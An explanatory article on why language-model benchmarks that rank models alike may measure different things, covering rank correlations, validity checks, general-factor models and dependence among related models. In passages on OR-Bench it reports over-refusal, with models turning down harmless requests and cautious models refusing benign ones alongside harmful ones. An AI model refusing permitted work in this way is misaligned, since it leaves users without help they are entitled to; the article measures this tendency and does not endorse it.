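# Why benchmarks that look alike by model scores can differ in what they measure, and how to test that

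## What does it mean for two benchmarks to be alike?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, called items, together with a rule for scoring a model's answers. Researchers and companies use benchmarks to compare large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. GSM8K, one of the best known, consists of grade-school math word problems. A model's score is the share of problems for which its final answer exactly matches the stored answer.

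A benchmark is defined by its scoring rule as much as by its questions, so applying two scoring rules to the same questions makes two benchmarks, and their results can differ widely. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case from CTI-Bench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. On one task, Google's model Gemma-4 produced only two answers out of 1,000 that the scoring program could read, and both were right. Its score is 100% as a share of the readable answers but 0.2% as a share of all the questions.

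A benchmark's construct is the ability or tendency its makers want to measure, as distinct from the score. For GSM8K, it is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Unlike a person's height, a construct cannot be observed directly, a comparison that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) borrows from the social sciences. A GSM8K score also depends on reading comprehension and plain arithmetic, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed.

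When someone calls two benchmarks alike, they may mean the scores, the questions or the construct. Score similarity is how closely two benchmarks agree in ranking the same models. Content similarity is how much their questions resemble each other in subject, wording or required steps. A person can judge this by reading the questions. In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) used software to convert each benchmark's questions into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists were. People usually want to know whether two benchmarks share a construct, which has to be inferred.

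### From a table of scores to a correlation

Comparing benchmarks by model scores starts with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. The models in the table are the model sample. Here is a small example with five models and two benchmarks, one of arithmetic problems and one of history questions. The models, benchmarks and scores are all invented.

| Model (invented) | Arithmetic score | Arithmetic rank | History score | History rank | Rank difference | Squared |
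|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 92 | 1 | 79 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Birch | 88 | 2 | 76 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Cedar | 85 | 3 | 83 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Dogwood | 61 | 4 | 52 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Elm | 34 | 5 | 41 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The usual measure of score similarity is the Spearman correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two rankings agree. A value of 1 means identical order, −1 means exactly reversed order, and 0 means no consistent relation. When no two models tie, the formula is

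ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. The squared differences in the table add up to 6, and n is 5, so ρ = 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Only the order counts. If Elm had scored 5 in arithmetic instead of 34, the result would be the same.

Repeating the calculation for every pair of columns gives a correlation matrix, a square table with the benchmarks along both edges. The diagonal is all ones, because every benchmark correlates perfectly with itself, and the halves on either side of it mirror each other. The number of pairs grows quickly as benchmarks are added. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis, which makes 1,128 distinct pairs.

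Desai and colleagues ran the models themselves, but a table assembled from published results has many gaps, because few models have scores on every benchmark. *A fast and loose clustering of LLM benchmarks*, a forum post, first filled each gap with an average score. The benchmarks then grouped by release date, because those of the same age had been run on the same models. To fix this, the post compared each pair of benchmarks only on the models they had in common. That is sensible, but neighbouring cells of the matrix can be based on different models.

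### The model sample is part of the result

The correlation between arithmetic and history has no single value until someone specifies the models. If we drop Dogwood and Elm from the invented table but keep the items, scoring rules and remaining scores the same, the squared differences still add up to 6, but n is now 3, so the correlation falls from 0.7 to 1 − 36/24 = −0.5. If we instead add to the full table five weak models that rank last on both benchmarks, in the same order, the correlation rises to 1 − 36/990, or about 0.96. All three figures are correct, each for its own set of models.

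Agreement between real benchmarks also depends on which models are compared. *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?* (Perlitz, Gera and colleagues, 2024) compared Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, with MT-Bench, where a language model grades replies in short conversations. It used Kendall's tau, another rank correlation, which weighs the pairs of models that both benchmarks order the same way against the pairs they order oppositely. Tau ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on the number of models included. Agreement was lower among models of neighbouring rank than among models drawn at random, as expected, since small score differences flip easily.

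The problem is worse for models released years apart, which will rank alike on almost any benchmark, as the research group Epoch AI points out in *Benchmark correlations*. One benchmark in Epoch AI's collection covers models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. The older model would probably lose on any serious test of language ability. A high correlation over such a span is therefore weak evidence that two benchmarks have anything particular in common, and it is little help in choosing between the three best current models.

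### Four combinations of score and content

Score similarity and content similarity can each be high or low, and real pairs of benchmarks fill all four cells.

| | Similar content | Different content |
|---|---|---|
| **Similar model order** | The same news questions with and without answer options | Emotional-intelligence questions and exam questions |
| **Different model order** | Two sets of tasks on speeding up software | Harmless requests that a model might refuse, and reasoning problems |

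*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) put 150 news questions to six chatbots twice, once with five answer options and once with none. Accuracy was lower without the options, but the ranking of the six chatbots was identical. The two versions are about as alike as two benchmarks can be, but that does not settle what they measure. Choosing the right answer from a list and producing it without one are different skills, and a chatbot that is good at finding news would do well at both. The versions also share any faults in the questions or the answer key, so an error there would affect both, and they would still agree.

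Changing a benchmark's format can also change how models rank. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) removed the answer options from two sets of difficult exam-style questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, and several models changed rank significantly. This may be partly because the options contain clues to the right answer. When they trained a small model on MMLU-Pro's options without the questions, it picked the right option 41% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

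It is more puzzling when benchmarks with similar content rank models differently. GSO and SWE-fficiency both test whether an AI system can make real software run faster without breaking it, and both compare the result with a reference solution. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares the eight systems that appear on both public leaderboards. In GSO's order from first to eighth, their SWE-fficiency ranks are 3, 4, 1, 7, 5, 6, 2 and 8, which gives a Spearman correlation of 0.452. The system built on GPT-5 is seventh on GSO and second on SWE-fficiency.

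GSO and SWE-fficiency could disagree because they score solutions differently, even if they measure the same ability. GSO gives a point for a correct solution at least as fast as the reference and no points otherwise. SWE-fficiency averages speed ratios and penalizes failures so heavily that the ten worst of its 498 tasks carry between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in a system's score. When Chen and colleagues rescored the SWE-fficiency results by GSO's rule, the correlation rose to 0.762, but it fell to 0.238 when they rescored the available GSO results by SWE-fficiency's rule. The scoring rule evidently accounts for a good part of the disagreement. The rest could come from the tasks themselves or from having only eight systems to rank.

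Benchmarks with different content can rank models similarly. Scores on *EQ-Bench* (2023), a test of emotional intelligence, correlated strongly with scores on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and more weakly with scores on another test of emotional intelligence. *Benchmark^2* (2026) also reports close agreement (a Kendall's tau of 0.80) between EQ-Bench and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, such as writing a certain number of words. Understanding emotions in text may take the same general competence as passing exams, EQ-Bench may mostly measure that competence, or the other emotional-intelligence test may be the poor one. The correlations fit any of these explanations. A shared format can also create agreement. Wu and colleagues found that scores on MMLU's history questions track scores on its chemistry questions more closely than they track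 scores on a separate history benchmark.

Benchmarks that differ in both content and how they rank models often measure different constructs. OR-Bench, for example, tests for over-refusal, the habit of turning down harmless requests. Desai and colleagues found that its average absolute correlation with reasoning, knowledge and comprehension benchmarks was 0.52 to 0.62 lower than with other over-refusal benchmarks, which fits over-refusal being a separate tendency. But low agreement can also be a sign of unreliable scores. Berriche and colleagues ran the same ten models on the cybersecurity benchmark SecEval twice, once by its original procedure and once by a standardised one. The questions were the same, but the two rankings correlated at 0.03. A benchmark this unstable will correlate weakly with almost any other, whatever its questions are about.

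Two benchmarks with a strongly negative correlation can be closely related, unlike two with a correlation near zero. In Desai and colleagues' data, models that do well at refusing harmful requests tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, because they also refuse harmless ones. The two kinds of benchmark rank the models in roughly opposite orders, so their score similarity is low by definition, even though a single disposition towards caution could produce much of both results.

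### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced this problem long before language models existed, since they cannot observe intelligence or anxiety directly either. Most of the research on benchmarks uses two of their ideas.

Convergent validity is evidence that measures of the same construct agree. Two benchmarks of mathematical reasoning have it if models that do well on one also tend to do well on the other, even when the questions and format differ.

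Discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs agree less than measures of the same construct do. A mathematics benchmark lacks it if its scores correlate as strongly with scores on a history benchmark as with scores on another mathematics benchmark.

To show that two benchmarks measure the same thing, one needs evidence that their scores correlate with each other and that they correlate less with scores on unrelated benchmarks. The second comparison is necessary because scores on nearly all benchmarks correlate to some degree. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that tests need both kinds of evidence, and they proposed a design that varies both the construct and the method of testing. The idea is awkward to apply to language models because the classic procedure checks a new test against one that earlier work has validated, and Desai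 and colleagues note that few if any benchmarks have been validated. If two reasoning benchmarks disagree, one of them may be bad, or the two may rest on different but defensible ideas of what reasoning is.

Most benchmark papers do little to check what their benchmarks measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmark papers from leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is meant to measure, and an argument that the tasks resemble real work was enough to count. Only 35.2% compared their results with those of other benchmarks for similar abilities, which is the least that a check of convergent validity requires. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. In the rest,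 a reader cannot tell whether the model in third place is really better than the one in fourth, but a rank correlation uses that order as if it were certain. These figures are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers independently agreed only moderately, and the sample omits benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

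## How closely do benchmark scores agree in practice?

Benchmarks rank language models in a fairly similar order, even when they cover different subjects. Epoch AI publishes a matrix of Spearman correlations between benchmarks, with models as recent as Claude Opus 4.5, and the typical correlation is 0.73. Epoch AI also sorted the benchmarks by hand into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation is only about 0.1 higher for two benchmarks in the same category (0.79) than for two in different categories (0.68).

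Epoch AI describes these figures inconsistently. Its summary gives 17 benchmarks and a median of 0.73, while its account of the method gives 15 benchmarks and an average of 0.73. The summary also gives 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories, and the account of the method reverses the two. The summary's category figures are probably right, because it also says that agreement is nearly as high across categories as within them, which implies that it is lower across categories. The gap is small either way.

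Some pairs of benchmarks in the matrix have only five models in common. Five models can be ranked in 120 ways, and 14 of those rankings have a Spearman correlation of at least 0.7 with any given ranking, so two unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.7 by luck about 12% of the time. The typical value over more than a hundred pairs is much steadier than the value for any single pair.

Epoch AI also combines the scores into one number per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The median correlation between a benchmark and the index is 0.90, which is high partly because the index is calculated from those same benchmarks. Even so, one benchmark correlates with it at only 0.46.

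### Larger samples of models

Other studies have measured agreement with different models and benchmarks. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used scores taken in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) used the second version of that site's Open LLM Leaderboard. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used newer benchmarks and scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compiled published scores for models released from 2019 to 2025.

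All four also estimated how much of the variation in scores a single dimension could explain. Factor analysis does this by reducing a table of correlations to a few hidden variables, called factors. Principal component analysis is a closely related method that usually gives a similar figure. Some of the correlations below are Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves instead of the ranks.

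| Source | Models | Benchmarks | Correlation between benchmarks | Variance on the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Mean 0.73 (Pearson) | 66% |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair | 15 or 17 | Typically 0.73 (Spearman) | – |
| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 | All 15 pairs positive (Spearman) | 76% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 0.63 to 0.87, implied by the factor | 75% |
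| Krakauer | 39, with many gaps | 8 | Mean 0.82 (Pearson) | 90%, from 19 models and 5 benchmarks |

Haznitrama and colleagues' ten benchmarks cover varied tasks, including graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), programming (LiveCodeBench), competition mathematics and command-line work. Only one factor passed parallel analysis, which they used to decide how many factors to keep. This method keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than a factor from random data would.

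A benchmark's loading measures how strongly its scores follow a factor. Here the loadings range from 0.768 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions, to 0.943 for GPQA Diamond. Squaring a loading gives the share of the benchmark's variance that the factor accounts for, which averages 0.75 across the ten benchmarks. Multiplying two benchmarks' loadings gives the correlation expected if they share nothing but the factor. For GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, that is 0.943 × 0.926, or 0.87, although one tests science and the other tests coding.

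The older data show much the same pattern, but nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests consist of questions from MMLU, so they share a source and a multiple-choice format. A test of law, business ethics and philosophy correlates at 0.99 with one that mixes marketing, computer security and general facts. Ilić and Gignac point out that varied mental tests given to people correlate at only about 0.45 to 0.50.

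The lowest correlation among the 12 tests, 0.35, is between two sets of questions from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. Ilić and Gignac had classified one set as quantitative reasoning and the other as mathematical accomplishment. Both are short, at 51 and 41 questions, and short tests give noisier scores. The six shortest tests correlate at 0.63 on average, compared with 0.73 for all 12. But noise is unlikely to fully explain the low correlation, because Ilić and Gignac's reliability estimates for the two sets (0.74 and 0.87) would allow a correlation of up to about 0.8.

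### Where agreement breaks down

Krakauer reports a correlation of 0.04 between HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MMLU-Pro, and suggests that programming and hard general knowledge are nearly independent. The sample is too small to support this. Krakauer does not say how many models this correlation is based on, but only nine models have scores on all six benchmarks in that part of the analysis. With nine models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.04 runs from about −0.64 to 0.69.

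By contrast, in Haznitrama and colleagues' much larger sample, the loadings of MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench imply a correlation of 0.76 between general knowledge and programming. HumanEval's age may partly explain the discrepancy. By the time MMLU-Pro appeared in 2024, the leading models could already solve most of HumanEval's problems, which left little variation in their scores to correlate.

Krakauer's pair counts are also inconsistent. One passage mentions 28 positive correlations among six benchmarks, but six benchmarks make only 15 pairs. The number 28 matches the pair count for a separate set of eight mostly older benchmarks, which does not include MMLU-Pro.

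Krakauer finds that the first component explains less of the variance among newer models. On four benchmarks (MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and the competition-mathematics benchmark MATH), it accounts for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven models from the following months, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer reads this as a sign that models had begun to specialise.

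The last of these figures is weak evidence. If every pair of four benchmarks correlates at r, the first component's share is (1 + 3r)/4, so even unrelated benchmarks would give 25%. Small samples push the share higher by chance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores of seven models at random, one shuffle in 20 gave 64% or more, and with four models this would happen more often. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to confirm a second factor. A comparison on five benchmarks, in which the share fell from 92% to 77%, is somewhat better evidence, but it has only seven models in each period.

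The clearest reversal is between MATH and MuSR, which tests reasoning over long stories such as murder mysteries. Their scores correlate at about 0.5 across Sha and Zhao's 4,576 models, but at −0.64 among the 188 models with public scores for each subtask, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the different mix of model sizes. But when they adjusted for size, the correlation stayed negative in the group of 188 (−0.63) and positive in the larger group (0.32), so something else about the selection must matter too.

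Some correlations are more stable across subgroups. BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, correlates with MMLU-Pro at 0.96 in the full sample and at 0.88 to 0.97 in the seven subgroups that Sha and Zhao tried.

Benchmarks with unusual tasks tend to agree less. *A Statistical Audit of Physical AI Benchmark Redundancy* (2026) reports an average Spearman correlation of 0.487 between pairs of 12 benchmarks for models meant to understand the physical world, although every pair correlates positively. Haznitrama and colleagues tested models on a picture version of Raven's matrices, a classic test of abstract reasoning. Scores were almost unrelated to the average of 11 standard benchmarks (r = 0.09) but correlated at 0.87 with scores on ARC-AGI 2, another set of visual puzzles. Only six models had scores on both puzzle tests, so the 0.87 correlation is weak evidence.

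Similar tests can rank models differently even when the first component explains most of the variance in benchmark scores. In Berriche and colleagues' cybersecurity data, one component accounts for 95% of the variance. Yet CTI-Bench and AthenaBench, which both ask models to score the severity of software vulnerabilities, rank the same ten models with a Kendall's tau of only 0.29. This can happen because a few very strong or very weak models can produce most of the variance while the order of the models between them differs from one benchmark to the other. The two benchmarks also have incompatible rules for reading and scoring answers.

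### Benchmark agreement testing

Developers use benchmark agreement testing to validate new benchmarks. They run a set of models on the new benchmark, correlate the scores with those from a trusted benchmark, and take a high correlation as evidence that both measure the same thing. They can use the same test to validate a cheaper version of an existing benchmark. Developers who want to show that their benchmark measures something new look for a low correlation instead.

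Correlating benchmark scores checks only convergent validity, and a correlation of 0.7 is weak evidence that two benchmarks measure the same thing, because benchmarks from different categories typically reach 0.68. Perlitz and colleagues analysed more than 50 benchmarks, with results up to January 2024, and found that whether benchmarks appear to agree also depends on choices that developers often make without explanation.

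Measured agreement depends partly on which trusted benchmark developers compare a new benchmark with. AlpacaEval, which tests how well models follow instructions, agreed closely with Chatbot Arena but only moderately with MT-Bench, although researchers generally think Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench measure similar abilities.

Agreement also depends on which models are compared, not only on how many. When Perlitz and colleagues split the models by strength, Kendall's tau was just under 0.5 among the weakest, below 0.2 among the middle group and around 0.3 among the strongest. Different benchmarks almost never had the same top three models in the same order.

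Measured agreement also depends on the correlation formula. For the invented arithmetic and history scores given earlier, the Spearman correlation is 0.70, Kendall's tau is 0.60 and the Pearson correlation is 0.96. The Pearson correlation is high because Dogwood and Elm are far behind on both tests, and those large gaps outweigh the disagreement among the top three. With a pass mark of 0.8, the two tests would pass on the Pearson correlation but fail on the other two measures. In real data, Perlitz and colleagues found that Kendall's tau and the Pearson correlation rise and fall together but differ by a fairly constant amount, so it makes no sense to use one pass mark for both.

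They recommend comparing a new benchmark with the combined results of several suitable benchmarks, using at least ten randomly chosen models, and reporting agreement separately for models of similar strength. They would judge the new benchmark by whether it agrees with the combined reference better than other benchmarks do, rather than by a fixed pass mark. This last suggestion seems the most useful, because it accounts for the high agreement that benchmarks generally show with one another.

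These steps make the result more stable, but they do not establish what it means. Combining benchmarks averages out their quirks, but it can also average out the specific ability a developer cares about. The combined score may then mostly reflect general competence, so almost any benchmark would agree with it. Perlitz and colleagues warn against treating high agreement as proof that two benchmarks measure the same qualities. They cite Liu and colleagues (2021), who found high agreement among question-answering datasets and concluded that the field did not need more of them.

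A later paper, *Benchmark^2*, scores the quality of 15 benchmarks partly by how well each agrees with others in its domain, measured by average Kendall's tau across 11 models. AIME 2024, a set of competition-mathematics problems, has the lowest agreement (0.52) but the highest overall quality score, because it separates models well and stronger models in a family rarely fail problems that weaker ones solve. Low agreement therefore does not necessarily mean that a benchmark is bad, although some of the disagreement could be noise because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems.

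The five mathematics benchmarks agree with one another at 0.69 on average, while a group that mixes exam knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence averages 0.73. If agreement were enough to validate a benchmark, these averages suggest it would be easier to validate an emotional-intelligence benchmark against exam questions than one mathematics benchmark against another.

### Grouping benchmarks by scores alone

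If similar scores meant similar abilities, we could learn what benchmarks have in common without reading the questions. The forum post on clustering mentioned earlier took this approach with Epoch AI's data, comparing 27 benchmarks by three methods and settling on four groups. One group included chess puzzles, software engineering, web development and office work. Another included science questions, competition mathematics and GeoGuessr, in which a model guesses where a photograph was taken.

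This approach assumes that models score similarly on two benchmarks because the benchmarks require similar skills, and not just because some models are stronger overall. It also assumes that the measured distance between benchmarks reflects the benchmarks and not the choice of models. The post converted each score to the number of standard deviations above or below the average of all models tested on that benchmark, then averaged the differences over the models tested on both benchmarks.

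Suppose two benchmarks rank their shared models identically, but the second also has results for many weak, older models. A model with an average score on the first would be well above average on the second, so the method would place the two benchmarks far apart. Two benchmarks could also have very few models in common, since the method required only one shared model per pair.

Even a stable group doesn't show why its benchmarks belong together. The post's author guessed that chess belongs with software engineering because both require multi-step reasoning, and said that GeoGuessr's position might be noise. The chess explanation is plausible, but FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, also requires many steps and is in a different group.

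## Why would unrelated benchmarks rank models the same way?

If some models are better than others at nearly everything, two benchmarks will rank them alike even if the benchmarks test unrelated skills.

Suppose we standardise each benchmark's scores, so that they have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the model sample. Each score is then a loading times the model's general level, plus a remainder:

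z₁ = λ₁g + e₁

z₂ = λ₂g + e₂

Here g is the general factor, also standardised, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the two loadings. The remainders e₁ and e₂ are independent of g and of each other. The correlation between two standardised scores is the average of their product, which multiplies out to

z₁z₂ = λ₁λ₂g² + λ₁ge₂ + λ₂ge₁ + e₁e₂.

The average of g² is 1, because g has a variance of 1. The other three terms average zero, because each is a product of independent quantities. That leaves r = λ₁λ₂, the product of the loadings.

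If two benchmarks each have a loading of 0.9 on the general factor, their correlation is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. The general factor accounts for 0.9², or 81%, of the variance in each benchmark. The other 19% is specific variance, which the two benchmarks do not share, so one could test chemistry and the other translation. The specific part has a standard deviation about 0.44 (√0.19) times that of the full scores. If translation scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a model's particular strength or weakness in translation, together with noise, typically moves its score by about 9 points, which is enough to reorder models of similar general ability.

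The correlation also does not show how much of the agreement comes from the general factor. All of the 0.81 could come from that factor. But if both loadings were 0.7, the factor would contribute only 0.49, and the rest could come from a correlation of about 0.63 between the parts of the scores that the factor doesn't explain. The benchmarks would then have a good deal in common besides general ability.

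In real data, the parts of benchmark scores that a general factor doesn't explain are not always independent. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single general factor across a leaderboard's benchmarks, but also a leftover positive correlation between MMLU and GSM8K. The paper attributes this correlation to MMLU's science and mathematics questions, which draw on the same mathematical ability as GSM8K. It also reports a leftover negative correlation between HellaSwag, which tests everyday common sense, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions.

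### A wider range of models raises the correlation

Loadings are not fixed properties of a benchmark. They depend on how much the models in the sample differ in general ability.

The correlation between two benchmarks depends on how much the tested models differ in general ability. Suppose each unstandardised score is the model's general ability plus an independent remainder with a variance of 0.25. If general ability has variance V across the models, the correlation is V/(V + 0.25). With the same questions, scoring and remainder variance, the correlation is 1/1.25, or 0.80, when V is 1, and 0.1/0.35, or about 0.29, when V is 0.1.

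Variance grows with the square of the range, so a sample with a tenth of the variance still covers almost a third of the range. If general ability had risen steadily and models had appeared evenly over six years, restricting the sample to models from a two-year period would lower the correlation from 0.80 to about 0.3. In practice the correlation would fall less, because developers release small and large models at the same time, which preserves some of the spread in ability.

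The benchmarks in Epoch AI's matrix cover very different spans of model release dates. METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, covers models from 2019 to 2025. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* suggests that the long span helps explain some high correlations for METR Time Horizons and FrontierMath, even though current models differ on them.

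Model size can have the same effect as time. Sha and Zhao give the example of someone deciding whether to switch from a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to one with 70 billion. The larger model will generally do better on both MATH and MuSR, even though scores on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated in the smaller sample.

A low correlation in a narrow sample therefore doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure different abilities. In the example above, general ability affects both benchmarks just as much when the correlation is 0.29 as when it is 0.80. The correlation is lower in the narrow sample because other factors, including noise, account for more of the variation in scores.

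### Correlation without a single ability

The equations so far treat g as one quantity, but the same correlations can come from many small abilities. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and explained this by a single general factor of intelligence. As evidence, he pointed out that any two columns in a table of these correlations are roughly proportional, a pattern he called a hierarchy. A single factor produces this pattern because each correlation is then the product of two loadings.

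Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor*, reproduced the pattern with dice. The score on each of ten imaginary tests was the sum of a set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test each. The other 36 counted towards several, but never more than five. Thomson and a group of students threw all 145 dice once for each of 36 imaginary boys, then calculated the correlations between the tests. The results passed Spearman's test for a general factor, although no die affected all ten scores.

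The correlation between two such tests is the number of dice they share divided by the square root of the product of their dice counts. Two of the tests had 20 and 21 dice and shared five, which gives 5/√420, or 0.24.

Thomson had chosen the overlaps deliberately, so the experiment showed only that such a pattern was possible. The later version of the theory, in *The Factorial Analysis of Human Ability* (1951), leaves the overlaps to chance. Suppose there are N small, independent and equally important abilities. One test draws at random on a fraction p₁ of them and another on a fraction p₂. On average they share p₁p₂N abilities, so the expected correlation is

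r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂).

With 1,000 abilities and two tests that each draw on 810 of them, about 656 are shared. The correlation is therefore 656/810, or 0.81, the same as with two loadings of 0.9. The two formulas always agree if each test's loading is the square root of the fraction of abilities it draws on. Thomson works through four tests that draw on 5/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 2/6 of the abilities, and their six expected correlations are identical to those of a single-factor model.

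These are averages, and chance overlaps can depart from them. Thomson counted every possible arrangement for an imaginary mind with six abilities and for one with twelve. Departures from the single-factor pattern were common in both, but their variance was less than half as large with twelve abilities, and with thousands they would almost disappear.

*g, a Statistical Myth* (2007), an essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, repeats the exercise in a computer simulation. Eleven tests drew on 2,766 independent abilities, only three of which affected every test. In the scores of 1,000 simulated people, one factor accounted for 48% of the variance, and a standard statistical check gave no evidence that a second was needed. Across a thousand repetitions, the first factor's share averaged 29%. The first factor usually explains more than that in language-model benchmarks, but Thomson's model can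 produce higher figures if each test draws on a larger fraction of the abilities.

The model also looks least natural here. To match the loadings of GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench in Haznitrama and colleagues' data, the science questions would have to draw on 89% of all abilities and the programming tasks on 86%. Spearman made the same objection about human tests, and Thomson replied that two tests might draw on most of a limited region of the mind. Something similar is plausible for benchmarks, since most ask an AI system to read a problem and write an answer, which leaves out a great deal that it might be able to do.

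Tredoux (2025) objects in *A Gaggle of g's* that the theory assumes the general ability it is supposed to explain away. If any test can draw on any of the small abilities, each is already a piece of general ability, and the fractions are just loadings under another name. The objection is right about the algebra, and it corrects the idea that chance alone makes tests correlate, since tests that share none of the abilities would not correlate at all. In Thomson's model, then, chemistry and translation benchmarks correlate because they draw on many of the same small abilities.

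But it still matters whether general ability is one thing or a thousand. A developer who improves a single general ability will raise every score, but if there are a thousand separate abilities, the developer has to improve many of them to get the same result, because improving one will barely change any score. Thomson did not think the mathematics could show which was true of people, and warned in 1916 against concluding that general ability was a fiction.

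### What could make some models better at everything

Whatever g consists of, it has to differ between models, because something identical in every model affects all their scores in the same way and cannot create correlations by itself. Nearly all of the models in these studies are transformers, a type of neural network, trained on overlapping collections of internet text. Krakauer suggests that the shared text could create positive correlations. It can contribute indirectly, because if all developers use similar text, the models trained on more of it will improve at much the same mixture of skills.

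The amount of computing used in training is one obvious possible explanation. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), earlier research found that a handful of components explain much of the variation in scores, and that within some families of models these components rise log-linearly with training compute, so each tenfold increase in computing adds about the same amount. But model size, measured by the number of parameters, explained only 25% of the variance in the general factor in Ilić and Gignac's sample, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes.

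Many developers no longer publish the sizes of their models, so *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses release dates instead. Release date stands in for several things that improve models, including more computing, better data and better training methods. In Krakauer's data, a straight-line time trend explains between 47% (on GSM8K) and 72% (on GPQA Diamond) of the variance in scores. After that trend is subtracted, the first component still explains 77% of the variance on five benchmarks, down from 90%. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 19 models, but general improvement over time does not seem to explain all of the agreement between benchmarks.

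Benchmarks also share basic requirements. A model has to understand the question, follow the instructions and give its answer in a form the scoring program can read. A model that tends to ignore instructions to answer with a single letter will lose points on both history and chemistry tests. This effect should fade as models improve, because a skill that every model has mastered no longer causes differences in their scores.

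Developers' choices can produce the same pattern. Krakauer points out that AI companies train their models with known benchmarks in mind, which creates a feedback loop that human intelligence testing lacks. A company that works on mathematics, coding and science at the same time will release models that improve in all three, whether or not progress in one helps the others.

Another possibility is contamination, where a model has seen a benchmark's questions during training, which inflates its score. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) lists this as a common weakness of automated benchmarks. If some developers' training data contain questions from many benchmarks and other developers' data contain few, contamination will raise the correlations between benchmarks. But if a model has seen the questions from only one benchmark, its unexpectedly high score there will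 tend to lower that benchmark's correlation with the others.

### Related models are not independent observations

A correlation from several hundred models is less precise than it looks because many of those models are closely related. Developers release several versions of one model, and other people adapt published models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how alike two models are by how often both chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

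When two of the 71 models on HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University, both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. That average covers 14,042 questions. For 349 models and 12,032 questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

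Models agreeing more often than random guessing would predict is weak evidence that relatedness matters. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two students who had never met would make many of the same mistakes. Comparing pairs of models on the same questions gives better evidence. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, after adjusting for accuracy and other characteristics, agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same base architecture. On HELM, the difference for models from the same company was only about 2 points.

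Some pairs of models were nearly identical. Two of Meta's Llama models, one of which can also process images, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions both missed. For a Google model and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. Names and developers are therefore not always enough to identify which models are effectively duplicates.

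More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Kim and colleagues also found this in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. So choosing one model from each company would remove some of the dependence, but probably not all of it, especially among the strongest models.

The main danger with benchmark correlations is false precision. Suppose five unrelated models give a Pearson correlation of 0.7 between two benchmarks. The usual formula gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.98, so we learn very little from the result. If we add 19 near-copies of each model, the correlation is still about 0.7, but the formula counts 100 models and gives an interval from 0.58 to 0.79, even though we have learned nothing new about the benchmarks. Real families of models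 are not perfect copies, so the true uncertainty lies somewhere in between.

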